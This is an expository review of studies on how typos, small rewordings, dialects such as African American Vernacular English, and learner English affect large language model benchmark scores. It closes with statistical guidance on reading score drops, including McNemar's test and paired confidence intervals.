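Most of these tests are in English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator for twelve languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Greek and Russian. MulTypo replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps letters according to each language's keyboard. It swaps two neighbouring letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, since swaps often happen when one hand moves too early. It adds more typos to longer words and leaves numbers unchanged.

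People found MulTypo's errors fairly convincing. In English, they judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for a generator that did not account for keyboard layout. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo did no better than the simpler generator.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families at rates of one, four and seven typos per ten words. The tasks were natural language inference, multiple-choice questions, maths problems and translation. They put typos only in the test examples, not in the instructions, to avoid confusing the effect of misreading a question with that of misreading the task.

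Scores fell on every kind of task, but by different amounts. At the lowest rate, Qwen's average score on inference barely changed, while its score on one set of reading questions fell from just over 50 to about 45. On maths problems, its accuracy fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model can often guess the meaning of a damaged sentence well enough to choose a label, whereas in a maths problem an early misreading affects every later step.

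The scoring also makes inference look more robust than it is. Guessing among three labels gets about 33% right, so accuracy on inference has little room to fall, while guessing the answer to a maths problem gets almost nothing right. Between the lowest and highest typo rates, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% on maths. It lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on inference, but only a little more than a quarter on maths.

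Accuracy also depended on the kind of typo. At four typos per ten words, Gemma 3 4B solved 42.7% of the maths problems with MulTypo's errors, 36.2% with errors from Wikipedia's edit history, and 26.0% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. This may be because models saw many realistic typos in training. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which could explain part of the gap if the other two methods sometimes altered a quantity.

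Typos did less harm in English than in most other languages. Relative to its clean score, Gemma's average score at the lowest typo rate rose by 2% in English and fell by 1.5% in German, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text in each language and the models' familiarity with the Latin alphabet. Not every dataset covers every language, so some of the variation may come from differences between the tasks.

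Two common ways to improve a model's answers did not make it more robust to typos. Putting up to five solved examples in the prompt raised scores but left the gap between scores on clean and altered text almost unchanged. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the untuned ones.

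### FLUKE and the effect of the task

Brittlebench and MulTypo often change many words at once. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) instead made one small linguistic change per example, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or misspelling a word. It covered six tasks: working out whom a pronoun refers to, finding names, judging sentiment, spotting contradictions in dialogue, following instructions and solving maths problems.

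GPT-4o wrote the changed versions. For the first four tasks, people then checked that each text was fluent and contained the intended change. Other annotators labelled these texts without seeing the original labels, to determine whether the correct answer had changed, and the researchers discarded texts that had become ambiguous. The researchers checked the instructions and maths problems themselves. This left about 100 examples for each combination of change and task.

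Their score is not a score drop. If *o* and *m* are 1 when the model answers the original and the modified example correctly, and 0 otherwise, then

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|.$$

*U* is the percentage of examples whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If five answers out of 100 change in each direction, the score drop is zero but *U* is 10%. Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements because a model that succeeds only after a rewording still depends on the wording. For finding names, where an answer can be partly right, *U* is the average size of the change in score.

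The table shows *U* for some of the changes, averaged over eight models for the first two tasks and five for the others.

| Change | Pronouns | Names | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 7.6 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 26.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Unfamiliar names and places | 8.2 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 24.4 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

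The effects depend heavily on the task. Passive sentences reverse the usual order of people, which makes pronouns harder to resolve but has little effect on arithmetic. Capital letters help models find names, but in the instruction task, some models confused capitals in the request with an instruction to use capitals. A suite of transformations chosen for one task could therefore miss the main weaknesses in another.

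The largest figure for names mostly reflects better performance. When Otmakhova and colleagues replaced familiar names and places with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, models usually found the names more easily, which a conventional test would have recorded as an improvement. Negation is different because it often changes the correct answer, and models that still gave the old answer in those cases had failed to account for the negation.

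In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural changes to grammar, meaning and style affect models more than corrupted letters do, which seems to contradict Brittlebench. Much of the difference comes from the amount of change, since FLUKE's spelling test makes a minimal edit while Brittlebench garbles about half the words. FLUKE's natural changes also include negation. Setting negation aside, the effects of a passive sentence and a misspelling in maths differ by about two problems in a hundred.

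The study also compared older fine-tuned models with large language models on the same examples. On pronouns, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 had average *U* scores of 11.9 to 13.2, and the five large models ranged from 7.7 (GPT-5) to 12.7 (GPT-4o). On names, the order partly reversed. The older models scored 7.4 to 8.6, while GPT-5 scored 9.3 and DeepSeek R1, another model trained to reason before answering, scored 13.0.

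DeepSeek R1's score on names was above 8 for every change, even trivial ones. Some of this may be variation between runs, which *U* also counts. Repeating the unaltered examples would show how much of it is. Telling GPT-5 which kind of change the text contained did not consistently help.

### Do larger models outgrow the problem?

Comparing Llama with Claude, for example, cannot isolate the effect of model size, because the two also differ in training. Comparing models within one family is better, though developers may train the sizes somewhat differently.

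Larger models in a family usually handle typos better, but the result depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues report relative drops at one typo per ten words. The table also gives the drops in points, calculated from their figures.

| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 2.4 points (9.9%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) | 2.3 points (3.7%) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 1.7 points (9.5%) | 2.5 points (7.9%) | 1.7 points (4.3%) |
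| Qwen 3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 1.7 points (5.7%) | 4.0 points (8.2%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as many points as the smallest models in their families, but their clean scores were more than twice as high, so their relative loss was less than half as large. In Qwen, the third family, size did not reduce the relative loss.

Brittlebench shows a clearer benefit from model size when prompts contain typos. Typos lowered scores by 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points for the three Qwen 3 models, from smallest to largest, and by 9.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for Llama 3.1 70B. The benefit is small for an eightfold or ninefold increase in size. It also disappeared when the prompt contained solved examples, with Qwen 3 32B losing 18.3 points and the two smaller Qwen 3 models about 9 each.

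In FLUKE's maths test, average *U* fell from 10.8 for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.2 for the 70B version, then rose to 5.5 for the 405B version. For spelling changes, it fell from 10 to 2 and stayed there. For negation, it was 22, 17 and 18 for the three models in order of size. Part of the drop from 8B to 70B may reflect higher accuracy, since a model that easily solves almost every problem has few borderline answers to flip.

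Another benchmark, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), tested six models on French text with light and heavy changes. Keyboard typos harmed performance most. Larger models kept more of their accuracy under heavy changes, but size did not consistently improve Brier scores, which penalise confident wrong answers, so a larger model may make fewer errors and still be overconfident in those it makes.

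Evidence about the wording and format of prompts is more divided. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell systematically with size within each series of models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an older, contrary result by Cao and colleagues. The standard deviation of scores across rewordings rose from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama 2's chat model to 0.156 for the 70B version, whose scores on its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

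*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the prompt format for questions about images. Accuracy varied less across formats for the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models (2.6 points for the 32B version, compared with 7.1 for the 7B version), but more for the larger of two Gemma 3 models (5.9 points for the 27B version, compared with 3.9 for a smaller one).

Studies that compare models across families tend to find no reliable benefit from size. *LANTERN* (2026) found none for multiple-choice questions and instruction following, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found none across ten models. The second study covered only models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

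Differences in training can matter more than size. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what voice-assistant users want. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its successor of the same size. The comparison used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

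Larger models usually keep a greater share of their accuracy when a text contains typos, but no model family in these experiments became immune to them. Increasing model size also does not reliably fix sensitivity to prompt format.

It is unknown whether the newest models have changed this, since a search of preprints from June to October 2026 found no perturbation tests of models released since mid-2026. The most recent model it found was GPT-5.4, which *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* ran with and without built-in reasoning. That test used 100 examples per dataset, so each question counts for one percentage point, and it cannot reliably detect drops of 2 or 3 points like those Claude Opus 4.5 showed in Brittlebench's reasoning test.

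## Experiments with dialect and style

Unlike a typo, which is a mistake, a dialect is a form of a language with its own vocabulary and grammar. In African American Vernacular English (AAVE), for example, "He don't have no camera" means "He doesn't have a camera". The sentence follows a rule called negative concord, in which a negated verb takes "no" instead of "a" before its object, and the two negatives express a single negation. Around 33 million people speak AAVE, according to *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024).

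A score drop on AAVE text differs from one caused by typos because the dialect isn't a mistake the writer can correct. People who write in AAVE may have to switch to Standard American English, the variety that most benchmarks use, to get answers as good as other people's.

### Turning a catalogue of grammar into code

Most dialect transformations draw on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. Linguists compiled it from 175 published studies and used a four-level scale to rate how common each feature is in each variety.

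*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned the research literature on AAVE into rules for 11 of the dialect's features. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) then covered 189 eWAVE features and 50 dialects. Both tools use a parser, a program that labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Each rule finds a particular pattern of labels and rewrites the matching words. Three of VALUE's rules would change the invented sentence "There are some students who don't have a camera" as follows.

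1. The parser labels "there" as a word that introduces something, not as a place. The rule replaces "There are" with "It's", giving "It's some students who don't have a camera."
2. The parser labels "who" as the start of a clause that describes the students. AAVE allows speakers to omit it, giving "It's some students don't have a camera."
3. The parser labels "camera" as the object of a negated verb, and "a" makes it indefinite. Negative concord gives "It's some students don't have no camera."

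The conditions prevent many bad edits. The first rule would not change "Put it there", and the third would not change "don't have the camera". Errors still occur where a rule has exceptions. For example, AAVE speakers can omit a possessive ending, but a rule that always omits it also turns the brand name "Reese's Pieces" into "Reese Pieces".

Multi-VALUE uses eWAVE's ratings to set how often it applies each rule. It applies features that are pervasive in a dialect 100% of the time, those of middling frequency 60% of the time, and rare ones 30% of the time. It never applies absent ones.

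Speakers of the dialects checked both tools. For VALUE, three AAVE speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. For every rule tested, most of them accepted over 90% of its uses. For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged 92 rules, all of which were more than 81% accurate. But a sentence with five features, each 95% likely to be right, has only a 77% chance of being entirely right. When speakers judged whole questions, they accepted 82.7% of those in Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican Americans, and 66.1% of those in Indian English.

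### First results

VALUE's rules, combined with a dictionary of AAVE words and spellings, had a small effect on RoBERTa's accuracy. It fell from 94.6% to 92.4% on film-review sentences and from 83.6% to 82.8% on MNLI, but rose from 66.4% to 67.8% on a small inference dataset. In NL-Augmenter's experiments, by contrast, look-alike letters lowered the accuracy of classifiers of the same generation by tens of points.

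Ziems and colleagues also measured how often each rule turned a correct MNLI answer into a wrong one. Negative concord did so in 6.9% of cases, omitting "who" or "that" in 5.9%, omitting words such as "are" in 4.2%, and leaving verbs uninflected ("She study linguistics") in 2.9%. The model's most common error with negative concord was to mistake unrelated statements for contradictions, perhaps because it had learned to associate extra negative words with that label. The percentages exclude answers that changed from wrong to right, so the net drop in accuracy was smaller.

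Multi-VALUE produced larger drops on a test in which a model answers a series of linked questions about a passage. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. RoBERTa scored 81.8 in Standard American English, 81.5 in Chicano English, 79.1 in Appalachian English, 76.6 in African American English, 76.1 in Indian English and 68.8 in Singaporean English. The rules changed 85% of the questions for Indian English but only 22% for Chicano English, which shares most of its grammar with Standard American English. An early mistake could also make the model fail later questions that the rules left unchanged.

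The paper reports a relative drop of 18.9% for Singaporean English, but that figure is the 13-point drop divided by the lower score. Dividing by the clean score, as is usual, gives 15.9%.

Results for newer models are harder to interpret. In *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 68.4% on the standard tasks and 56.1% on VALUE's AAVE versions before further training. After further training on several varieties of English and on ordinary instructions, it averaged 64.0% on the standard tasks and 65.6% on the AAVE versions. AAVE is unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so the two averages probably also differ in something else, such as the mix of tasks or the model's ability to answer in the required format. The initial 12-point gap is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of dialect.

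### Six dialects on three benchmarks

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in BoolQ (yes/no questions from Google users), SciQ (school science) and MMLU. They left the answer options and any supporting passages in Standard American English. The table gives accuracy on all questions for GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, in that order.

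| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7 / 85.4 / 71.3 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 94.3 | 71.5 / 61.3 / 34.1 |
| Chicano | 87.3 / 84.8 / 70.9 | 97.6 / 96.6 / 94.1 | 70.8 / 61.1 / 34.1 |
| Appalachian | 86.4 / 83.9 / 70.3 | 97.2 / 96.4 / 93.3 | 70.5 / 60.3 / 34.5 |
| Southern | 85.9 / 83.3 / 69.3 | 97.2 / 96.3 / 93.5 | 70.2 / 59.9 / 34.1 |
| African American | 85.9 / 82.7 / 67.8 | 97.0 / 96.1 / 93.3 | 69.7 / 59.7 / 34.2 |
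| Indian | 85.4 / 81.2 / 68.1 | 96.5 / 95.8 / 92.7 | 68.9 / 59.4 / 34.7 |
| Singaporean | 84.6 / 79.8 / 66.5 | 96.1 / 94.7 / 91.7 | 68.7 / 58.5 / 34.1 |

The largest drop in the table is 5.6 points, but the abstract reports "up to a 20% reduction in accuracy". The 20% figure comes from a second analysis, which covers only the questions that a model answered correctly in Standard American English. Pan and colleagues prefer this analysis because it isolates questions that the model can answer. However, it counts answers that change from right to wrong without counting those that change from wrong to right.

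When MMLU questions were reworded with Singaporean grammar, Gemma missed 21.6% of those it had previously answered correctly, about 855 questions. It also correctly answered about as many that it had previously missed, so its accuracy stayed at 34.1%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of Gemma's answers were probably close to guesses, which any rewording could change. The result is good evidence that Gemma's answers are unstable, but not that it answers Singaporean speakers less accurately.

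Counting only the questions that the rules changed makes almost no difference for Singaporean English, because the rules changed over 99% of the questions. It matters for Chicano English, where they changed 58% of the MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini answered 65.4% of these changed questions correctly, compared with 66.5% of the same questions in Standard American English, a drop of about 1.1 points. The paper instead compares the 65.4% with the model's 71.5% on the full benchmark, which gives a drop of 6.1 points. This overstates the effect of the dialect because the changed questions were harder than average even in Standard American English. For Gemma on BoolQ, the same kind of mismatched comparison makes a drop of about one point look like a gain.

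### The most damaging rules

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. The table gives the drop in points for some of these rules, measured on the questions that each rule could change.

| Rule | Drop | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| "It is" for "there is" | 3.1 | 1,629 |
| Adding "can or not?" to a question | 3.0 | 3,759 |
| Forming the passive with "give" | 2.7 | 895 |
| Moving a phrase to the front | 1.8 | 14,760 |
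| "Y'all" for "you" | 1.3 | 1,377 |
| Omitting prepositions | 1.2 | 28,036 |
| Omitting "is" or "are" before a noun | 1.0 | 5,911 |
| Omitting plural endings | 0.3 | 16,804 |

In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether there is a difference between a maid of honour and a chief bridesmaid. When the question began "is it a difference", the model answered "yes".

According to the abstract, three rules ("it is" for "there is", "y'all", and omitting "is" or "are") explain most of the performance drop in several dialects, but this is true only for the questions where each rule applies. The "it is" rule affects about 5% of the questions, while omitting prepositions affects 86%. In Singaporean English, which has both features, omitting prepositions accounts for almost seven times as many lost correct answers as "it is". A developer who wanted to improve a model for Singaporean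 speakers should probably start with prepositions, although their effect per question is smaller.

Whether the rules reinforce each other depends on which questions are counted. Pan and colleagues combined three Singaporean rules on 4,452 questions. Across all the questions, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, while the drops from applying each rule separately added up to 1.2. Among only the questions that the models had first answered correctly, the combined drop was 5.8 points, less than the 8.3-point sum of the separate drops, probably because some questions failed under more than one rule.

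### Whether the rules exaggerate a dialect

In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) object that applying eWAVE's rules directly produces exaggerated and often outdated text. They asked native-speaker linguists to rate each feature again. The new ratings of how users write matched eWAVE's only 34% of the time. Some mismatches may be slight, such as a 3 in place of a 4, but the ratings determine how often Multi-VALUE applies a rule.

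Multi-VALUE's output also contained errors. In one passage, it changed "That sounds like an exciting adventure!" to "That sound an exciting adventure!" Another sentence described full car parks as a sign that local people eat at a restaurant, but the transformed version no longer mentioned the local people. A model may fail on such text because information is missing. eWAVE also omits vocabulary and spelling, so an "Australian" text made with it can have unusual grammar but still contain American words such as "gas station".

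The paper's finding that models should not reproduce up to 90% of eWAVE's features reflects what speakers want in a chatbot's replies. It does not mean that 90% of the features are inauthentic, since a speaker may use "youse" and still not want a chatbot to say it.

DiaLLM indirectly supports the objection. Painter and colleagues trained models to write in three dialects, using several methods. The method that most aggressively optimised a reward for the number of eWAVE features in the text was GRPO, but people didn't judge its output the most dialectal. The evaluation was small, with 25 prompts and two annotators per dialect, but it suggests that adding more features to a text doesn't make it more authentic.

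Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, also suggests that rule-made dialect text is further from ordinary writing than dialect speakers' own rewrites are. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the rules for African American English raised the average perplexity of science questions about fivefold, from 47 to 241, and those for Singaporean English raised it to 1,196. When AAVE speakers rewrote benchmark questions for Lin and colleagues, perplexity rose only from 9.4 to 17.5. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured perplexity with different models and on different questions.

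A language model can do the rewriting instead. *EnDive* (2025) used GPT-4o with three example sentences per dialect, partly because Multi-VALUE's success rate varied between datasets and dialects. Oh and colleagues warn that models tend to return to standard grammar even when told not to, and that they can reproduce stereotypes. Their method combines a language model with rules that linguists have corrected. Native speakers judged its text more natural than an earlier system's in about 99% of comparisons, but the study did not measure whether more natural text changes the score drop on benchmark questions.

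Oh and colleagues tested whether models could identify a dialect. Even leading models got only about 70% right, and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English 33% of the time. They suggest that this failure may cause errors in question answering and reasoning, but they did not test the link, and a model can solve a maths problem without identifying the dialect it is written in.

### Text written by speakers

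Three studies compared dialect text generated by rules with text from speakers. For Multi-VALUE, speakers corrected the questions that the rules had got wrong. In Indian English, BERT's score dropped by 6.4 points on the rule-generated questions and 4.9 on the corrected ones, while RoBERTa's dropped by 5.7 and 4.1. The drop measured with the rules alone was therefore about 1.5 points too large. Ziems and colleagues describe the rule-based score as a lower bound on a model's performance in the dialect.

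In VALUE, RoBERTa scored 92.4% on rule-made film reviews and 92.0% on the speakers' version. These similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because 404 of the 592 sentences in the speakers' version were rule-made sentences that speakers had approved without changes.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, ReDial, is a stronger test because speakers of the dialect wrote the text. Thirteen AAVE speakers rewrote 1,216 maths, logic, programming and planning problems to sound natural while keeping all the necessary information. Other AAVE speakers checked that each problem sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAVE checked its content. The table shows accuracy for some of the models and how much it dropped.

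| Model | Standard English | AAVE | Drop | Drop with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | Not tested separately |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8 | 61.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Across all 13 models, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o's large drop comes mostly from the planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. These problems make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 80% of the drop. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved 66.2% of the AAVE planning problems, so it could understand many of the problems it had failed. Asking models to rephrase the problem in Standard English first did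 not close the gap, and it made responses longer and more expensive.

Lin and colleagues then added typos and other random changes to the standard problems until the text was as unexpected to the models as the AAVE versions. Llama 3.1 70B and the largest of three Phi-3 models still did worse on the AAVE problems than on the altered standard ones, so unfamiliar strings of characters don't fully explain AAVE's effect on these models.

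In ReDial, Lin and colleagues also used rules to insert AAVE features. Accuracy generally fell as the number of features increased, but even the version with the most features lowered it less than the speakers' text did. The rule-based score was therefore not a lower bound on accuracy with the speakers' text. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to phrases that grammatical rules don't cover, such as one speaker's use of "wrap it up" where the original said "encode the answer".

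Informality, rather than dialect, could also explain that example. "Wrap it up" is less precise than "encode", and a speaker of Standard English who retold the problem casually might have lost the same detail. ReDial has no control group of people who rewrote the problems informally in Standard English, so the performance drop it reports combines the effects of dialect, informality and free rewriting. The checks for missing information reduce this concern but cannot remove it, since a rewritten problem can contain every fact and still be less clear.

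Most models do worse on these dialects whether rules or people produced the text, but the size of the drop differs. Compared with the drop on the rules' unedited output, the drop was smaller or about the same when speakers corrected that output, and larger when they wrote freely. Rules are useful for finding which feature causes an error, because they can change one feature at a time, but measuring how well a model serves AAVE speakers requires text that AAVE speakers wrote.

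### Informal words, fillers and second-language English

Style differs from dialect in that the same person may write "probably" in a job application and "prolly" in a message to a friend. VALUE provides some evidence on informal wording because its dictionary of 1,988 word pairs came from tweets. The grammar rules alone reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews from 94.6% to 93.2%, and adding the dictionary reduced it to 92.4%. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.0% with the grammar rules and to 91.4% with the dictionary added. Informal vocabulary and spelling therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on each task.

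Some of that loss may come from changed meanings. The dictionary lists "def" as a replacement for "probably", although "def" usually means "definitely". That swap could change the label in an inference task, where the correct answer can depend on how certain a statement is.

Formality is harder to isolate. Tools such as perturber can ask a language model for a formal or casual version of a question, but the model may also shorten the question or make it vaguer when making it more casual. Human rewriters can do the same, as in ReDial. A fair test would need rewrites that differ in formality but match in length and detail.

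Filler words should be simpler to test, because they add nothing to the meaning. Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues found that an added polite phrase could halve the score of a voice-assistant model, but such a model has to label every part of a request. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tests large language models, includes the filler "like" among its dialect features, producing sentences such as "it's, like, such a mess". It usually applies about two features to each text, so its overall scores do not separate the effect of "like" from the effects of other features.

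Trans-EnV also covers the English of second-language learners. Lee and colleagues grouped learners by ten native languages and two levels of proficiency, basic and intermediate. They ran a grammar checker over learners' essays to find the errors typical of each group, then had a language model introduce these errors into six benchmarks. They also replaced difficult words with simpler ones. After each change, a second model checked that the meaning was the same.

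The seven models tested lost up to 12.5% of their performance on dialects and up to 46.3% on learner English. Each figure is the maximum over several hundred combinations of model, benchmark and variety, so typical drops must be smaller. Learner English also contained more changes, with 2.5 features per question in the ARC science questions, for example, compared with 1.7 for dialects. Models built for reasoning tended to be more robust, in line with o1-preview's small drop on ReDial.

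Some of the learner sentences are hard to understand. "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which loses the words that express the comparison. Llama-3.3-70B, the model that approved such changes, was sometimes too lenient when Tran used it to check perturber. Oh and colleagues found a similar fault in Trans-EnV's dialect instructions, where an example of a tense change also deleted the word "yesterday". The largest drops may therefore come partly from questions that no longer contain enough information to answer.

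Changes to inflection alone do much less harm. Omitting plural endings, which is common among learners and in Singaporean English, lowered the models' scores by 0.3 points in Pan and colleagues' study. In VALUE's analysis, uninflected verbs caused fewer new errors than any other feature. Such endings are often redundant. For example, "twice as many car" can only refer to more than one car. Omitting prepositions lowered scores four times as much as omitting plural endings, probably because a preposition often gives information that the rest of the sentence does not.

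## How to read a score drop

A score drop is the difference between two averages, so very different sets of changed answers can produce the same drop. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, before and after a typo function alters 600 of them. It gets 940 reviews right before the change and 900 after. The table shows what happened to the individual reviews.

| | Right after typos | Wrong after typos | Total |
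|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 890 | 50 | 940 |
| Wrong on clean text | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The score dropped 4.0 points because the classifier lost 50 correct answers and gained 10. In total, 60 answers flipped, or 6% of all answers. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, all 60 flips are among the 600 altered reviews, and the score on those reviews dropped 6.7 points (40 out of 600).

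The 4.0-point drop is an estimate of what a service would lose if typos were as common in its reviews as in the test. The 6.7-point drop is more useful for comparing transformations that alter different shares of the text. For example, the word-level changes in *NL-Augmenter* altered 67% of the SST-2 sentences on average, so their average drop of 5.8 points is about 8.7 points on the altered sentences.

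The 600 altered reviews may be longer or harder than the other 400, so the drop could differ from 6.7 points if every review had typos. The adjustment also assumes that answers to unaltered text stay the same, which is often false for large language models. When those answers change, the unaltered reviews can be used to estimate how many answers would change without typos. If 8 of the 400 had flipped, about 12 of the 600 altered ones would probably have flipped even without typos.

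### Testing whether chance explains the drop

McNemar's test compares the flips in the two directions and ignores every item whose result stayed the same. If typos had no overall effect on accuracy, the 60 flips should split about evenly, with 30 each way. For *b* lost answers and *c* gained ones, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-10)^2}{50+10} \approx 26.7.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value above 26.7 less than once in a million, so the drop is almost certainly not due to chance. Some of the 50 lost answers may still be correct, though, because the typos may have changed the review's true label.

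A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large the drop might be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each item. Here the difference is 1 for a lost answer, −1 for a gained one and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.04, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 - 0.04^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0076.$$

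The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 2.5 to 5.5 points. For the altered reviews alone, the same method gives 4.2 to 9.1 points.

This interval is paired because it compares each review with its own altered version. An unpaired interval, which treats the two scores as if they came from different reviews, would be 1.6 to 6.4 points. The difference matters more for small drops. If the classifier had lost 30 correct answers and gained 10, the paired interval would be 0.8 to 3.2 points, while the unpaired one would be −0.2 to 4.2, which includes zero.

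Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much precision testers can gain on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. With an unpaired test, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A paired test reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs help because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such comparisons, reports that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller calculates that, under simple assumptions about question difficulty, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half.

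A tester could instead set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes what the test measures. In one of his examples, a model's expected score on true/false questions rises from 67% to 75% at zero temperature, only because the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability.

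A second run on the clean text shows how many flips occur without any transformation. These flips should go in each direction about equally often, so they add more to the count of flips than to the net drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model as this kind of control.

A tester who makes ten typo versions of each of 1,000 reviews has 10,000 comparisons but only 1,000 independent reviews. Treating all the comparisons as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. On a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. For paraphrases, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the versions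 of a question together.

The same issue affects a result in Brittlebench, where Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on 83,870 questions. The model answered 3,413 questions correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 correctly only without it, which gives a McNemar statistic of 788. The 83,870 probably include up to four versions of each question, one clean and three altered, so the statistic overstates the strength of the evidence. Even if the four versions always gave the same result, the statistic would still be almost 200, so the benefit of reasoning isn't in doubt.

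A drop of zero also needs an interval. If the 2-point example above had the same flip rates in a sample of 174 sentences, its interval would run from about −1 to 5 points. To claim that a model is robust, a tester should decide beforehand the largest drop that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit.

### Why scores nearly always fall

Most transformations would lower a good model's score even if they changed its answers at random. If a transformation makes 5% of a classifier's right answers wrong and 5% of its wrong answers right, a classifier with 940 right answers and 60 wrong ones loses 47 right answers and gains 3, so its score drops by 4.4 points. A classifier with 500 of each loses 25 and gains 25, so its score stays the same.

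In general, if *a* is the clean accuracy and *q* is the share of answers that flip, the expected drop with two labels is

$$qa - q(1-a) = q(2a-1).$$

With four answer options, a wrong answer that changes at random has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, so the break-even accuracy is 25% instead of the 50% for two options. In a maths problem with a free-form answer, a random change almost never corrects a wrong answer, so random changes lower accuracy at any starting level.

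Three of the four classifiers in *NL-Augmenter* scored between 91% and 94% on clean text, and at that level almost any disturbance should lower accuracy. The consistency of the "quasi-systematic" drops is therefore weak evidence that the models have a separate weakness for each transformation. The drops are still real, and a service that loses 4.4 points is less accurate whatever the cause.

The size of a drop is more informative than its direction. Look-alike letters lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 94% to 56%. A random disturbance would have to flip 43% of the answers to cause the same drop. Replacing every answer with a coin toss would flip about half, so the look-alike letters must have removed most of the information the model used.

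To show that a model has a specific weakness, a tester can compare the transformation with a control that disturbs the text about as much but lacks the feature being tested. Lin and colleagues, for example, used standard problems filled with typos as a control for their AAVE versions.

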